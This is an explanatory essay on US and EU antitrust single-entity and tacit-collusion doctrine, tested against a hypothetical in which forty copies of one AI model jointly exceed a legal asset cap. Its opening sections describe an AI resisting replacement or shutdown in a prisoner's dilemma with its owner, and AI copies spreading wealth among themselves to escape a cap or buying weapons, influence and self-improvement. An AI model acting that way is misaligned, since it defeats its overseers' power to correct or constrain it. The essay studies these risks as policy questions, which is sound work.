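# Antitrust Single-Entity and Tacit-Collusion Law Applied to Many Copies of One AI Model

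## The problem of many copies and the antitrust concepts it draws on

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, restricts what businesses may do to limit competition among themselves or to shut out rivals. Much of it depends on how many actors there are. A cartel needs at least two members, so a court may have to decide whether the defendants are independent businesses or parts of one and, if they are independent, whether they acted together or merely behaved alike. On the first question, US courts apply the single-entity doctrine, the rule that parts of one enterprise cannot conspire with each other. The Supreme Court laid down this rule for a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary in *Copperweld* (1984). The corresponding concept in the European Union is the undertaking, an economic unit that may consist of several legal persons. On the second question, US and European courts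 have had to deal with tacit collusion, in which firms, without any agreement, keep prices or output at collusive levels because each anticipates the others' reactions.

Courts developed these rules for companies. It is an open question whether they could apply to an AI model that runs as many copies at once, and the answer would matter a good deal if AI systems one day owned property. Suppose a law limited what one AI may own, and forty copies of the same model were then found to hold the property. Could a court treat the forty copies as a single enterprise without proof of an agreement among them?

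### What copies share

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots and software agents consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights can duplicate them exactly, like any other file. A copy, or instance, is one running process of the model, and an operator with enough chips can start thousands from the same weights.

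Copies of a model share its weights but may have nothing else in common. Each works under instructions, usually a standing text from its deployer (the person or company that puts the copy to work and on whose behalf it acts) followed by particular requests. Each also has a memory, which at its simplest is the text of the conversation so far, and whatever tools the deployer has connected, such as a web browser or a payment account. Two copies might negotiate the same lease, one for the landlord and one for the tenant, with neither able to read the other's instructions. But copies can also share nearly everything. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that someone who makes a copy may carry over the weights alone, the weights and the standing instructions, or the entire conversation up to that point. In the last case, the copies start out identical and diverge only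 as they receive different inputs.

Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so copies of one model can work for deployers who have never dealt with one another or with the developer.

Common weights also do not determine whether copies have common goals, where a copy's goal is the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about. A copy with a shared goal acts to produce a gain for any of the copies, rather than only for itself as a copy with a self-regarding goal does. Even identical instructions can make copies rivals, as when each is told to maximise the balance of its own account.

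### The proposal to let AI systems own property

AI systems are currently property. Their owners decide what they do and may switch them off, and a contract with an AI is unenforceable at best. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving sufficiently capable systems the private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue in tort (for wrongful injury). The argument is game-theoretic and based on human safety, and it does not require AI systems to be conscious.

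Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that are at least as capable as people and whose goals overlap only partly with what people want. The company that owns such a system does better to replace it with one whose goals are closer to the company's own. The system does better to resist, because it can achieve nothing once it is off. They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disable the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off at peace.

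Enforceable contracts change the payoffs. People might sell computing power to an AI, which might in return supply a cure for some cancer. Both sides gain from such an exchange and can repeat it indefinitely, whereas a war would end trade. War also wastes resources. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40% from fighting and should accept a peaceful division that gives it more. The proposal includes property rights because a contract is worthless to a party that cannot keep what it earns. Salib and Goldstein note that corporations, which are not human, already have these rights.

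An AI allowed to earn money and own property might use its wealth to become dangerous. It could buy data and computing power to improve itself, or buy weapons and political influence, and if it grew strong enough it would no longer have any reason to trade with people. Salib and Goldstein respond by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence, or from improving their own capabilities without human oversight. It could also require them to disclose information to regulators, as public companies must, and to log the tasks on which they spend computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a breach had helped the AI towards ungovernable power, since a breach will often cause no immediate harm.

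Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short piece on the economic case for the same rights, relies on taxing and redistributing large fortunes to address inequality, whether humans or AIs hold them. These fortunes might be very large. In one of the piece's illustrations, AI agents consume half of all economic resources, and faster growth is supposed to make up for the loss.

These safeguards do not include antitrust law or an asset cap, a hypothetical legal limit on what one AI system may own. The closest thing to a cap is arguably a passing suggestion by Arbel and colleagues that voters might impose licences tying the size of an AI-run company to its record of trustworthiness. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) does discuss antitrust, but its subject is the market power of the companies that build AI models. Goldstein and Salib argue that competitors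 can cheaply train a model as good as the leader's about six months later, and they expressly set aside the markets for chips and cloud computing. The asset cap and the idea that antitrust doctrine might help a court apply one are therefore suppositions added to the proposal.

### Splitting assets among copies

A legislature that granted AI systems property rights might still want to cap their wealth. To enforce a ban on buying influence, a regulator has to find the purchase and show what it was for, whereas to enforce a cap it only needs to know what the AI owns. But a cap has to apply to some unit, and that unit is hard to define when an AI can easily be copied.

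A rich man subject to a $10 million cap on wealth could put the excess in his relatives' names, though they might keep it for their own purposes. A company could set up subsidiaries, but this would take some paperwork and leave a record of who owns whom. An AI whose copies share a goal has a more reliable nominee than either of these, because a second copy would spend the money on the same things and needs only computing power to run. Copies with self-regarding goals have much less incentive to split their wealth, since each would count money in another copy's account as a loss. Even then, a deployer could split the wealth by starting forty copies where one would have been enough. A tax whose rate rose with wealth would create the same incentive as a cap.

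Applying the limit to "one AI" requires deciding what counts as one. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview about the proposal, Filan asked Salib whether the unit is the weights, the weights and the software around them, or both of these plus a particular conversation, in which case every new chat would create a new property owner. Salib agreed that the matter was very unclear and doubted that there is any natural unit to discover. He would choose by weighing practical burdens, including the difficulty of tracking the unit over time and the problems caused by conflicting preferences inside it. He observed that the law has drawn such lines differently over time, since it used to give property rights to the household, in effect to the father, and now gives them to each member. Filan suggested that the ability to communicate might matter as well as similar preferences,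 so that two entities with much the same preferences would be separate owners if they could not coordinate. Salib thought that this did seem important.

An asset cap has to apply to some unit, and the two simplest choices both fail. If the unit is the weights, every copy in the world shares one allowance, including copies that work for people with no connection to each other, and a million copies under a $10 million cap would have $10 each. If the unit is the running copy, the cap limits very little, because anyone who comes near it can start another copy. A workable rule would have to group some copies together and treat others separately. Courts in antitrust cases have spent decades making similar decisions about companies, which is the main reason to study their reasoning.

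The doctrines can be tested on a hypothetical case in which a statute caps each AI's holdings at $10 million. Forty copies of one model hold $9 million each, or $360 million in all. In the same week, all forty buy the same scarce computing capacity without exchanging any messages.

Each copy alone is $1 million under the limit, but together they hold thirty-six times the limit. If the statute had an aggregation rule, which adds together the holdings of several persons, that might settle the matter. Without one, a regulator would have to persuade a court that the forty copies count as one AI for the purpose of the limit.

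The facts as stated don't show why the forty copies made the purchases. The copies may have read the same news and, because they have the same weights, reached the same conclusion separately. A single deployer may have told all forty to buy. Each copy may have bought because it predicted that the others would. Or someone may have made all forty from one conversation that already contained the plan. The copies exchange no messages in any of these cases, but a court could hardly treat all four alike.

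### The antitrust provisions

Whether the $360 million breaches the cap depends on how the invented statute is interpreted, and antitrust law could provide only an analogy. Real antitrust provisions apply to the separate question of whether the purchases themselves were anticompetitive, and they cover buyers as well as sellers.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts have long read this to cover only unreasonable restraints. A violation requires an agreement between at least two separate actors, meaning a conscious commitment to a common scheme, which may be unspoken. Section 2 prohibits monopolization, attempts to monopolize and conspiracies to monopolize. A single firm can commit either of the first two offenses, but size alone is not a violation. The firm must have monopoly power, or a dangerous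 probability of gaining it, and must also have engaged in exclusionary conduct.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by their associations, and concerted practices if they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. In a concerted practice, undertakings knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching an agreement. Article 102 prohibits one or more undertakings from abusing a dominant position.

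The two systems have broadly the same structure. A joint-conduct violation requires more than one actor and some form of coordination, while a single-firm violation requires market power. For a buyer, market power means roughly the ability to push prices below the competitive level or to keep rivals from getting supplies. Forty copies with $360 million would probably have no such power in a world market for computing capacity. They might have it in a narrower market, such as one kind of chip at one site in a week when little else was available. Much would depend on how a court defined the market.

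It is also unclear who the actors in the example are. As long as AI systems are property, the natural candidates are the deployers. A company that runs all forty copies is one buyer, while forty unrelated companies that run one copy each are forty buyers using the same software. The copies themselves become candidates only if the law allows them to own property and make contracts, as Salib and Goldstein propose.

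Suppose that it does. If the forty copies are one actor, they cannot conspire, because a conspiracy needs at least two parties. A regulator can then use only Section 2 and Article 102, which require proof of market power. If the copies are forty actors, a conspiracy is possible, but acting alike is not by itself unlawful in either system. US courts call it conscious parallelism when firms that are aware of each other's conduct behave similarly without having agreed to, and they require further evidence before inferring an agreement. The example lacks the most familiar kind of evidence, a record of communications among the buyers.

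The asset cap complicates the analogy further. In US conspiracy cases, defendants ordinarily plead that they are a single enterprise, because the plea defeats the charge if it succeeds. Under the cap, the regulator would argue for unity and the copies or their deployers would resist, since a finding that they are one AI would count their $360 million against a $10 million limit. A US decision that two companies were incapable of conspiring relieved them of liability, but a court would not necessarily be as ready to find unity when doing so imposes a burden.

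## The Copperweld rule and who counts as one entity in US law

Until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* in 1984, companies with a common owner could be charged with conspiring with each other. This intra-enterprise conspiracy doctrine came from *United States v. Yellow Cab* (1947), in which Morris Markin controlled both a taxicab manufacturer and taxi companies in four cities, most of which had once been independent. The government alleged a conspiracy that, among other things, kept the taxi companies from buying cabs from other manufacturers. The defendants argued that they were one integrated enterprise, but the Court responded that the Sherman Act concerns substance rather than form, and that commonly owned companies can restrain trade by conspiring as readily as independent ones.

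In *Kiefer-Stewart* (1951), the Court extended this to two wholly owned subsidiaries of the distiller Seagram, which had jointly refused to supply a wholesaler that would not keep to their maximum resale prices. The subsidiaries argued that they were only instruments of a single business. The Court dismissed the argument in a couple of sentences and said the rule applied especially to companies that held themselves out as competitors. It came closer to giving a reason in *Perma Life Mufflers* (1968), where it held that businesses that chose the privileges of separate incorporation also had to accept its obligations.

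A company could escape the doctrine by changing its legal structure, because lower courts agreed that a corporation could not conspire with its own unincorporated divisions. After losing *Kiefer-Stewart*, Seagram did this by turning its subsidiaries into divisions.

Some appeals courts tried to make the doctrine more sensible by examining how separate a parent and its subsidiary were in practice. Juries heard evidence about whether the two had separate managers, officers, customers, records, bank accounts and offices, and whether the subsidiary set its own policy. The Supreme Court reviewed that approach in *Copperweld*.

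### Copperweld v. Independence Tube

In 1972 Copperweld bought Regal Tube, a Chicago manufacturer of steel tubing, from Lear Siegler, which had run it as a division. Copperweld put Regal into a new, wholly owned subsidiary, and Lear Siegler promised not to compete with Regal for five years. David Grohne, a former president of Regal who now worked for Lear Siegler, then founded a rival, Independence Tube, and ordered a tubing mill from the Yoder Company.

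Copperweld's lawyer advised that the promise did not bind Grohne. Copperweld nevertheless sent Yoder a letter threatening to take any steps necessary to protect its rights, and Yoder withdrew within days of accepting the order. Copperweld also contacted banks that were considering loans to Independence. Independence found another supplier but opened nine months later than it could have.

A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired to restrain trade and that Yoder had not joined them. It awarded about $2.5 million, which the judge tripled, as antitrust law requires. Independence had dropped a Section 2 claim for attempted monopolization before trial, so the award depended on whether a parent and its subsidiary could conspire under Section 1. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the verdict because it considered the two companies separate enough to count as independent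 actors. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three.

Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, began by explaining why Section 1 is stricter than Section 2. Some agreements, such as price fixing among competitors, are illegal per se, so the plaintiff need not prove any harm to competition. Courts judge others under the rule of reason, weighing their actual effects, but even then the plaintiff need not show a threat of monopoly. The Court justified this strictness on the ground that when separate businesses, each making decisions in its own interest, agree to act as one, the market loses an independent decision-maker and the economic power moving in one direction suddenly grows.

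When two officers of a company agree on a price, they are not combining separate economic interests, because they were not pursuing any to begin with. The same is true of a company and its unincorporated division. A wholly owned subsidiary, unlike a division, has a separate legal personality, but the parent chooses between the two forms and can change its mind. It may prefer a subsidiary to reduce its taxes or satisfy a lender, reasons that have no bearing on competition. Regal had been a division of Lear Siegler for four years before it became a subsidiary of Copperweld, and the record showed no meaningful difference in how it operated. The majority saw no reason to make liability depend on that change.

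The Copperweld majority wrote that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have "a complete unity of interest", and compared them to a team of horses with a single driver. This unity differs from the common purpose of a cartel, though courts use similar words for both. In a 1946 case against tobacco companies, the Supreme Court held that a "unity of purpose" among the defendants could establish an illegal agreement. Cartel members have a common purpose because they have agreed on one, and each still wants as large a share of the profits as it can get. A wholly owned subsidiary acts for the benefit of its sole shareholder whether or not the two have agreed on anything.

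The Seventh Circuit had relied on evidence of Regal's independence, such as how it ran its business day to day. The Supreme Court majority held that such evidence could not make a wholly owned subsidiary a separate economic actor. Even a parent that rarely intervenes can take full control at any moment if the subsidiary stops serving its interests. Separate offices and officers merely show how the parent has chosen to organise itself.

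This reasoning depends on the parent's right to all the gains and its power to direct the business, which always go together when ownership is complete. The Court did not have to decide whether either would be enough alone. It expressly limited its holding to wholly owned subsidiaries and left open how the law should treat partly owned ones.

### The gap between Sections 1 and 2

The majority admitted that its reading left a gap in the statute. If two firms, each with a fifth of a market, agree to scare suppliers away from a newcomer, Section 1 applies. If a single firm with two fifths of the market does the same thing, the newcomer is no better off, but Section 1 does not apply, and Section 2 applies only if the conduct threatens to create a monopoly.

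The Court regarded the gap as deliberate. Vigorous competition by one firm often looks like a restraint of trade to the rivals that lose customers, and courts cannot always tell it from conduct that does lasting damage. If judges reviewed every act of a single firm for reasonableness, firms might compete less hard. The text of the Act also supports the majority, because a Congress that wanted to prohibit all unreasonable restraints would not have needed to mention contracts, combinations and conspiracies.

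The majority doubted that the gap was large. The government can challenge the original purchase of a subsidiary under Section 1 or the Clayton Act, which covers mergers. Afterwards the whole enterprise remains subject to Section 2 and the Federal Trade Commission Act, although how far a plaintiff may add up the conduct of its parts under Section 2 is a separate question. The majority added that the Supreme Court could have reached all its earlier findings of liability without the intra-enterprise doctrine. It explained *Yellow Cab* as a case about illegal acquisitions, and *Kiefer-Stewart* as one in which the subsidiaries could have been liable for conspiring with other wholesalers.

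### Justice Stevens's dissent

In dissent, Justice Stevens, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, thought the majority had reinterpreted earlier cases instead of accepting their stated reasoning. He counted at least seven decisions inconsistent with the new rule and quoted the Seventh Circuit's observation that every appeals court to consider the question had held that a parent and its subsidiary could conspire. Congress had not changed this interpretation in four decades.

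History also partly supported Stevens. The "trusts" that gave antitrust law its name were groups of affiliated corporations, and Senator Sherman, the Act's sponsor, had described to the Senate one that held together some forty corporations. Stevens thought it perverse to exempt the corporate arrangements most like these trusts from Section 1. The majority replied that Congress had been concerned with combinations formed to restrain trade, and that nothing in the debates dealt with the later conduct of companies that had combined lawfully.

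Stevens argued on economic grounds that harm depends on market power, however many actors hold it. A single firm may even be more dangerous than a cartel of the same size, since it has no members who might cheat. Separate incorporation can also increase the harm. A company might hide its ownership of a subsidiary that is undercutting a rival, or let a subsidiary risk bankruptcy in a price war when it would not take that risk itself. Threats to a supplier might also carry more weight when they come from two corporations. He suggested that Copperweld's letters may have frightened Yoder more than letters from Regal alone would have. The agreement in the case was meant to keep a competitor out and had nothing to do with running an integrated business efficiently.

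Justice Stevens, dissenting in Copperweld, would have relied on the rule of reason instead of redefining conspiracy. Affiliates that only coordinated their own business would not have been liable, because they do not eliminate any competition that would otherwise exist. A court could still have condemned a campaign by affiliates against an outsider.

This is a strong argument against Section 1's requirement of more than one actor, but a weaker one for making separate incorporation the test. Stevens accepted that a company and its division are one actor, because earlier cases required it. Under his approach, a parent planning such a campaign could avoid Section 1 by first merging the subsidiary into itself. Stevens showed that the majority's rule would leave some harmful conduct unpunished, and the majority more or less conceded this.

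*Why Copperweld Was Actually Kind of Dumb*, a law review article, also criticises the rule. It argues that courts don't need a theory of what a firm is to apply the single-entity defence, and that antitrust is a practical tool for carrying out policy choices.

### American Needle and Dagher

Twenty-six years later Stevens wrote for a unanimous Court in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), a case about competitors that had set up a joint company. The 32 teams of the National Football League (NFL) have separate owners, and each team owns its name, colours and logo. In 1963 the teams formed a corporation, NFL Properties, to license these for caps and other goods. For decades it licensed many manufacturers. In 2000 the teams voted to allow exclusive licences. Reebok then received a ten-year exclusive licence for headwear, and American Needle, a hat maker, lost its licence.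 American Needle sued, and the lower courts ruled that the teams were a single entity for licensing purposes.

The Supreme Court disagreed. Stevens wrote that "single entity" is perhaps a misleading name for the test, because a court does not ask whether the parties seem like one firm "in any metaphysical sense". It asks whether an arrangement joins separate economic actors with separate economic interests, and so deprives the market of independent centres of decision-making. The parties' being separately incorporated, or acting through a joint corporation, does not settle that question. In *United States v. Sealy* (1967), for example, the Court treated a single company as a group of conspirators because competing mattress makers controlled it and used it to divide territories.

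The teams did not count as one entity because each is an independently owned and managed business. They compete for fans, gate receipts, players and managers. More importantly, they could compete in licensing, since a hat maker could seek a logo from either the New Orleans Saints or the Indianapolis Colts. A decision to license all the logos together to one manufacturer removes that choice.

The league's lawyers argued that the teams needed each other because no team can play a football game alone. Stevens answered that nuts and bolts are useless apart, yet an agreement between a nut manufacturer and a bolt manufacturer is still an agreement. The need for cooperation might justify the agreement under the rule of reason, but a court reaches that question only after finding more than one actor. The lawyers also argued that the teams had a common interest in promoting the league, and Stevens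 replied that members of every cartel have a common interest too. The teams had not competed in licensing for decades, but this did not help the league's case because the agreement itself may have caused the lack of competition.

Stevens found it harder to classify the decisions of NFL Properties, a separate corporation with its own management whose revenues the teams mostly shared equally. But the teams controlled the corporation and still owned their trademarks, and only their own agreement stopped them from licensing separately. When a team voted on a licence, it had to consider its own profits as well as those of NFL Properties. The Court therefore treated the corporation's licensing decisions as those of 32 potential competitors. It sent the case back for a decision under the rule of reason, without holding the licence unlawful.

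In both decisions the justices looked at powers that nobody was using. Copperweld could take control of Regal, so the two were one enterprise. The teams were separate entities because they were still free to license on their own. Evidence that companies currently act together, or leave each other alone, may therefore do little to show whether they count as one entity.

The Court had been more favourable to a joint venture in *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006). From 1998 to 2002 Texaco and Shell refined and sold gasoline in the western United States through a jointly owned company, Equilon, which kept both brands and set one price for them. Service station owners alleged that this was price fixing. As Mondaq's *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* summarises the ruling, the Court found no agreement between competitors, because Texaco and Shell took part in this market only through Equilon. They had pooled their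 capital and shared the risk of loss and the chance of profit, so Equilon could set its prices like any other firm. The Ninth Circuit had condemned the pricing as an unnecessary restraint attached to a lawful venture. According to Troutman's *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher*, the Supreme Court held that this reasoning does not apply to a venture's core activity.

Equilon was setting the price of its own gasoline, whereas NFL Properties was licensing logos that belonged to the teams, which could still sell rights to them in competition with one another. *American Needle* also addressed whether the parties could conspire at all, while *Dagher* ruled out per se liability. A Federalist Society commentary notes that the Court in *Dagher* did not expressly exclude a rule-of-reason challenge, which the station owners had chosen not to bring.

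These decisions leave much of the law on joint ventures unsettled. In *American Needle*, the US government proposed that companies should be incapable of conspiring about operations they had "effectively merged", as long as the restraint did not significantly affect competition outside those operations. The Court declined to rule on the proposal but said the teams would have failed that test too. The law firm Pillsbury concluded in *In American Needle v. NFL, Supreme Court Holds That NFL Joint* that some joint venture decisions probably still count as those of one firm, but that the range of protected decisions may be narrow.

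### The cases Copperweld left open

When a parent owns less than 100% of a subsidiary, courts must decide how much of *Copperweld*'s reasoning still applies. *Forms of Joint Conduct and Collaboration*, a chapter in a handbook on proving antitrust conspiracies, finds that courts uniformly apply the rule when ownership is very close to complete. A court in Delaware treated more than 99% as full ownership, and courts in Oregon did the same with 97.5% and 91.9%. But one of the Oregon courts refused to do so at 75% and 60%.

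Other judges have regarded a majority of the shares as enough because it gives the parent control. A federal court in Georgia, for example, applied *Copperweld* to a 51% subsidiary in *Novatel* (1986). The Oregon approach instead emphasises the parent's interest in the gains, since outside shareholders who own a quarter of a company are entitled to a quarter of its profits. In *American Needle Ten Years Later* (2019), Lindsay, an antitrust lawyer, writes that courts are highly likely to treat a parent and even a majority-owned subsidiary as one entity, unless the minority shareholders have unusual protections. That exception would be sensible, because the argument for treating them as one depends on the parent's control, and the parent lacks that control if the minority can veto important decisions.

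A minority stake may be enough if other ties are strong. In *Citizens & Southern* (1975), which Stevens discussed in *American Needle*, an Atlanta bank had bought as much stock in each of several suburban banks as the law allowed, and friendly parties held much of the rest. The bank provided its services and logo to the suburban banks and supervised them closely, so they were in effect its branches. The Court held that Section 1 did not compel them to compete, since the bank had never set them up as competitors. The legal limit on ownership had shaped the whole arrangement, and the Court looked beyond who formally owned the shares. This helped the bank, however, and the suit was about competition rather than the ownership limit.

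Courts have had less difficulty with sister companies, meaning companies under one owner. *Kiefer-Stewart* involved two sister companies, and little of its reasoning survives *Copperweld*, which overruled earlier decisions to the extent they conflicted with it. If a parent forms a single enterprise with each of two wholly owned subsidiaries, it would be strange if the subsidiaries could conspire with each other. The Fourth Circuit accordingly treated sister companies as a single entity in *Advanced Health-Care Services v. Radford Community Hospital* (1990).

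The common owner need not be a corporation. In *Century Oil Tool v. Production Specialties* (1984), the Fifth Circuit held that two companies could not conspire when the same three people owned both and managed all their affairs. The Supreme Court had already refused, in *Sunkist* (1962), to find a conspiracy among three cooperatives that belonged to the same farmers, though it relied partly on a special immunity for agriculture. The argument for treating companies as one entity is weaker if their owners overlap only in part, or hold different shares in each company, because some owners may then lose when one company gains.

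In a franchise, the franchisor owns the brand and imposes detailed rules, while the franchisee usually owns the local business and keeps what is left after fees. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the two count as one entity in cases about clauses that stopped restaurants in a chain from hiring one another's staff. In *Williams v. I.B. Fischer Nevada* (1993), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the Jack in the Box chain and one of its franchisees were a single enterprise. In *Arrington v. Burger King Worldwide* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about Burger King, holding that the restaurants would have made independent hiring decisions without the clause. The Eleventh Circuit's view fits better with *American Needle*, which the Supreme Court decided after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Franchise contracts vary, though, and a franchisor and its franchisees might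 be separate when they hire staff but closer to a single entity in how they present the brand.

Courts disagree more clearly about hospitals and the doctors who practise in them. A company cannot ordinarily conspire with its own employees, although many courts make an exception for employees who act for their own benefit. Doctors on a hospital's staff often run competing private practices, and may gain if the hospital refuses to admit a rival to the staff. The Third Circuit held in *Weiss v. York Hospital* (1984) that a hospital cannot conspire with its medical staff, though the doctors can conspire among themselves. The Eleventh Circuit held in *Bolt v. Halifax Hospital Medical Center* (1990) that a hospital and its staff can conspire.

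A contract can also give one organisation extensive power over others in which it owns no shares. Four hospital groups in Ohio had agreed by contract to give financial and strategic control to a joint company, Premier Health Partners, and to share their revenue by a formula. A smaller hospital owned by doctors accused them of organising a boycott against it. As Lindsay recounts, the trial court held that control by contract was enough to make them a single entity. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in 2016 by two votes to one.

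The majority noted that the hospitals had kept their own boards, chief executives and tax returns, and that they still competed for doctors and patients. The dissenting judge gave more weight to Premier's authority over the hospitals. Premier's chief executive could remove the head of any hospital, and Premier controlled the hospitals' budgets, borrowing and dealings with insurers. The majority also considered evidence of an anticompetitive purpose relevant, but the dissenting judge did not, because a bad motive cannot make a single actor into separate ones.

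No jury decided the point, because the smaller hospital pursued only a per se claim and lost on other grounds. When the case returned to the Sixth Circuit in 2019, Judge Sutton wrote separately that the earlier dissent had been right, because he saw both a complete unity of interest and a single centre of decision-making. Three experienced judges thus disagreed about whether the same contract had left one actor or several.

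Other courts have found these arrangements difficult to classify. In a case brought by Washington State, a medical group called The Doctors Clinic had leased most of its assets to Franciscan, a hospital system. Franciscan paid the clinic's budget and controlled which medical professionals it hired. The two had no common ownership, and the state argued that this alone made them separate. In 2018, the court rejected that argument. But Lindsay reports evidence that the two still competed for patients, and a rise in the clinic's revenue did not raise Franciscan's by the same amount. The court left the question for a trial, but the parties settled before it took place.

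The Fourth Circuit found *Robertson v. Sea Pines* (2012) a much easier case. Competing real estate agents had formed a company to run their shared property listings, and its rules allegedly kept out cheaper rivals. The agents argued that the rules came from a single company, but the court held that the agents were still competitors and that the company's rules were their concerted action.

### Facts that courts weigh

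A parent and its wholly owned subsidiaries count as one entity as a matter of law. In other cases, the result usually depends on several facts, and courts disagree about how much weight to give each.

- Ownership: complete or nearly complete ownership strongly favours a single entity, while the effect of a bare majority is disputed. The absence of common ownership points towards separate actors but does not always decide the case.
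- Power to control: a court asks who can set budgets, dismiss managers and overrule decisions, even if nobody has recently used the power. A veto for minority owners, or a right to leave the arrangement, suggests that the parties are still independent.
- Profit and loss: unity is more plausible when all gains and losses reach the same owners. Sharing revenue is not sufficient, since cartels can do that too.
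- Actual or potential competition: the important comparison is with what the parties would do if the challenged arrangement did not exist. They may be potential competitors even if they have cooperated for decades.
- The decision at issue: the same businesses may be one actor when they sell something they own jointly and several when they deal with assets that each still owns.
- Legal and administrative separateness: separate boards, offices and tax returns carry no weight against full ownership, although some courts consider them when the parties are linked only by contract.

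## Adding up the conduct of related companies in US and EU law

Defendants normally raise the single-entity argument, but a regulator enforcing an asset cap would have to use it against them. Plaintiffs have rarely tried this in the United States, though two federal appeals courts have accepted it in principle. European authorities do it routinely, because EU law holds a whole economic unit responsible when one of its companies breaks the competition rules. Neither system requires proof that the related companies agreed with each other.

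### Lenox MacLaren v. Medtronic

Lenox MacLaren made bone mills, which grind bone into fragments for spinal surgery. In April 2000 it gave MSD USA, a company in the Medtronic group, the exclusive right to buy its mills and distribute them under another brand. MSD USA bought 500 in the first year, as the contract required, and never ordered more. It sold some and lent the rest to doctors and hospitals for free.

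Meanwhile PS Medical, another Medtronic company, was developing its own mill. In September 2006 a representative of MSD Japan, also part of the group, filed three identically worded complaints about metal fragments in the ground bone. When Lenox located the three surgeons who had supposedly complained, they denied it. MSD USA recalled Lenox's mills in October, but its employees had already begun arranging to replace them with PS Medical's mill. PS Medical started selling its mill in January 2007, used MSD USA's customer list to approach Lenox's former users, and went on to gain a monopoly.

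Lenox sued the parent, Medtronic, Inc., and three companies it wholly owned, directly or indirectly, for monopolization and attempted monopolization under Section 2. No defendant had done everything either offence requires. MSD Japan made the complaints, PS Medical held the monopoly, and MSD USA, which was not a defendant, carried out the recall. The trial court ruled against Lenox because the company could not prove either a complete offence by any one defendant or a conspiracy among them.

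In *Lenox MacLaren Surgical Corporation v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2017), Judge McHugh rejected that reasoning for the Tenth Circuit. Wholly owned sister companies cannot conspire under Section 1, and she saw no reason to treat conspiracy to monopolize differently, so Lenox could not have won by proving a conspiracy within the group. If it also had to prove that one company had committed the whole offence, a group could monopolize a market and escape liability by dividing the work among its subsidiaries. Because *Copperweld* had left the enterprise as a whole subject to Section 2, McHugh concluded that a court should add up the related companies' coordinated conduct and decide whether the enterprise had committed the offence.

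A company is not liable under this approach merely because it belongs to the group. In *Mitchael v. Intracorp* (1999), the Tenth Circuit refused to treat a subsidiary, its parent and its sister companies as one without evidence that the others had taken part in the challenged conduct. Lenox therefore had to show that each defendant took part in the scheme.

McHugh left open how much a company must participate to be liable. Medtronic argued that a company should be liable only if it had controlled, dictated or encouraged MSD USA's conduct. Lenox argued that any independent contribution to the scheme should suffice. The choice of test could decide whether a sister company such as PS Medical, which did not own MSD USA but profited from the recall, is liable.

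She also distinguished this approach from older doctrines such as piercing the corporate veil, in which a court disregards a company's separate legal personality and holds its owner liable for what the company did. Those doctrines can make a company liable even if it did nothing itself, and Lenox had expressly declined to rely on them.

Lenox lost the appeal anyway. It had earlier taken MSD USA to arbitration over the same events and received $246,000 for the wrongful recall. A plaintiff generally cannot sue twice over the same events, and this bar also protects new defendants whose interests are substantially the same as the original defendant's. Lenox's antitrust claim depended on treating MSD USA and the defendants as one enterprise, so the earlier arbitration barred the claim against all of them. Lenox replied that the companies should count as one only for antitrust liability, but McHugh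 held that it could not treat them as one enterprise to establish liability and as separate companies to avoid the bar.

The Tenth Circuit therefore never decided whether any Medtronic company was liable. It said the single-enterprise theory was viable in the abstract, but a later court could treat that statement as unnecessary to the result and so not binding.

### Arandell v. CenterPoint Energy

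The Ninth Circuit drew on *Lenox MacLaren* the following year in a price-fixing case. Large businesses in Wisconsin had bought natural gas directly from suppliers between 2000 and 2002. Their contracts typically tied the price to an index in a trade publication that relied on sales data from gas traders. In 2003 the federal energy regulator found that energy companies had manipulated such indices. Some had reported false data, and some had made wash trades. In a wash trade, two parties agree in advance to sell each other the same gas, which makes demand look higher without exposing either party to risk.

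The Reliant group traded gas through one company and sold it to businesses in Wisconsin through another, now called CenterPoint Energy Services. The buyers alleged that companies in the group had conspired with other gas companies to inflate the indices, and that CenterPoint had then sold gas at the inflated prices and passed the profits to the parent. Reliant admitted making wash trades. CenterPoint, which Reliant had wholly owned for 33 of the 34 months in question, replied that there was no evidence it had known of any scheme. The trial court agreed and ruled in its favour.

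Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Arandell Corp. v. CenterPoint Energy Services, Inc.* (2018), Judge Bea reversed that decision. The buyers had sued under Wisconsin's antitrust statute, but the state's courts follow federal decisions on the Sherman Act, so he applied *Copperweld*. In that case, the Supreme Court had written that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary always have a unity of purpose. Bea reasoned that a subsidiary that carries out part of its parent's illegal scheme therefore cannot have a separate, innocent purpose. In his view, affiliates could not rely on their unity when accused of conspiring with each other and then deny it when one of them had helped carry out a scheme.

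Only the purpose carries over from the group to the subsidiary. To be liable, CenterPoint itself still had to have acted to further the conspiracy, and it would owe damages only for the harm its own conduct caused. Bea distinguished earlier cases in which the plaintiffs had not shown such conduct, such as a Third Circuit case about insurance brokers, where they had not even alleged that the subsidiaries took part in the bid rigging.

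Selling the gas was enough in this case. CenterPoint argued that its own sales were unnecessary to the alleged scheme, because Reliant's trading company profited as soon as it sold the gas to CenterPoint. Bea answered that Reliant could not profit by moving cash from its right pocket to its left; the group gained only when somebody outside it paid the inflated price.

Section 1 and its Wisconsin counterpart both require an agreement, and *Arandell* left that requirement in place. The buyers still had to prove that Reliant had conspired with companies outside the group, a point CenterPoint chose not to contest at this stage. They did not have to prove a second agreement, between CenterPoint and its own affiliates.

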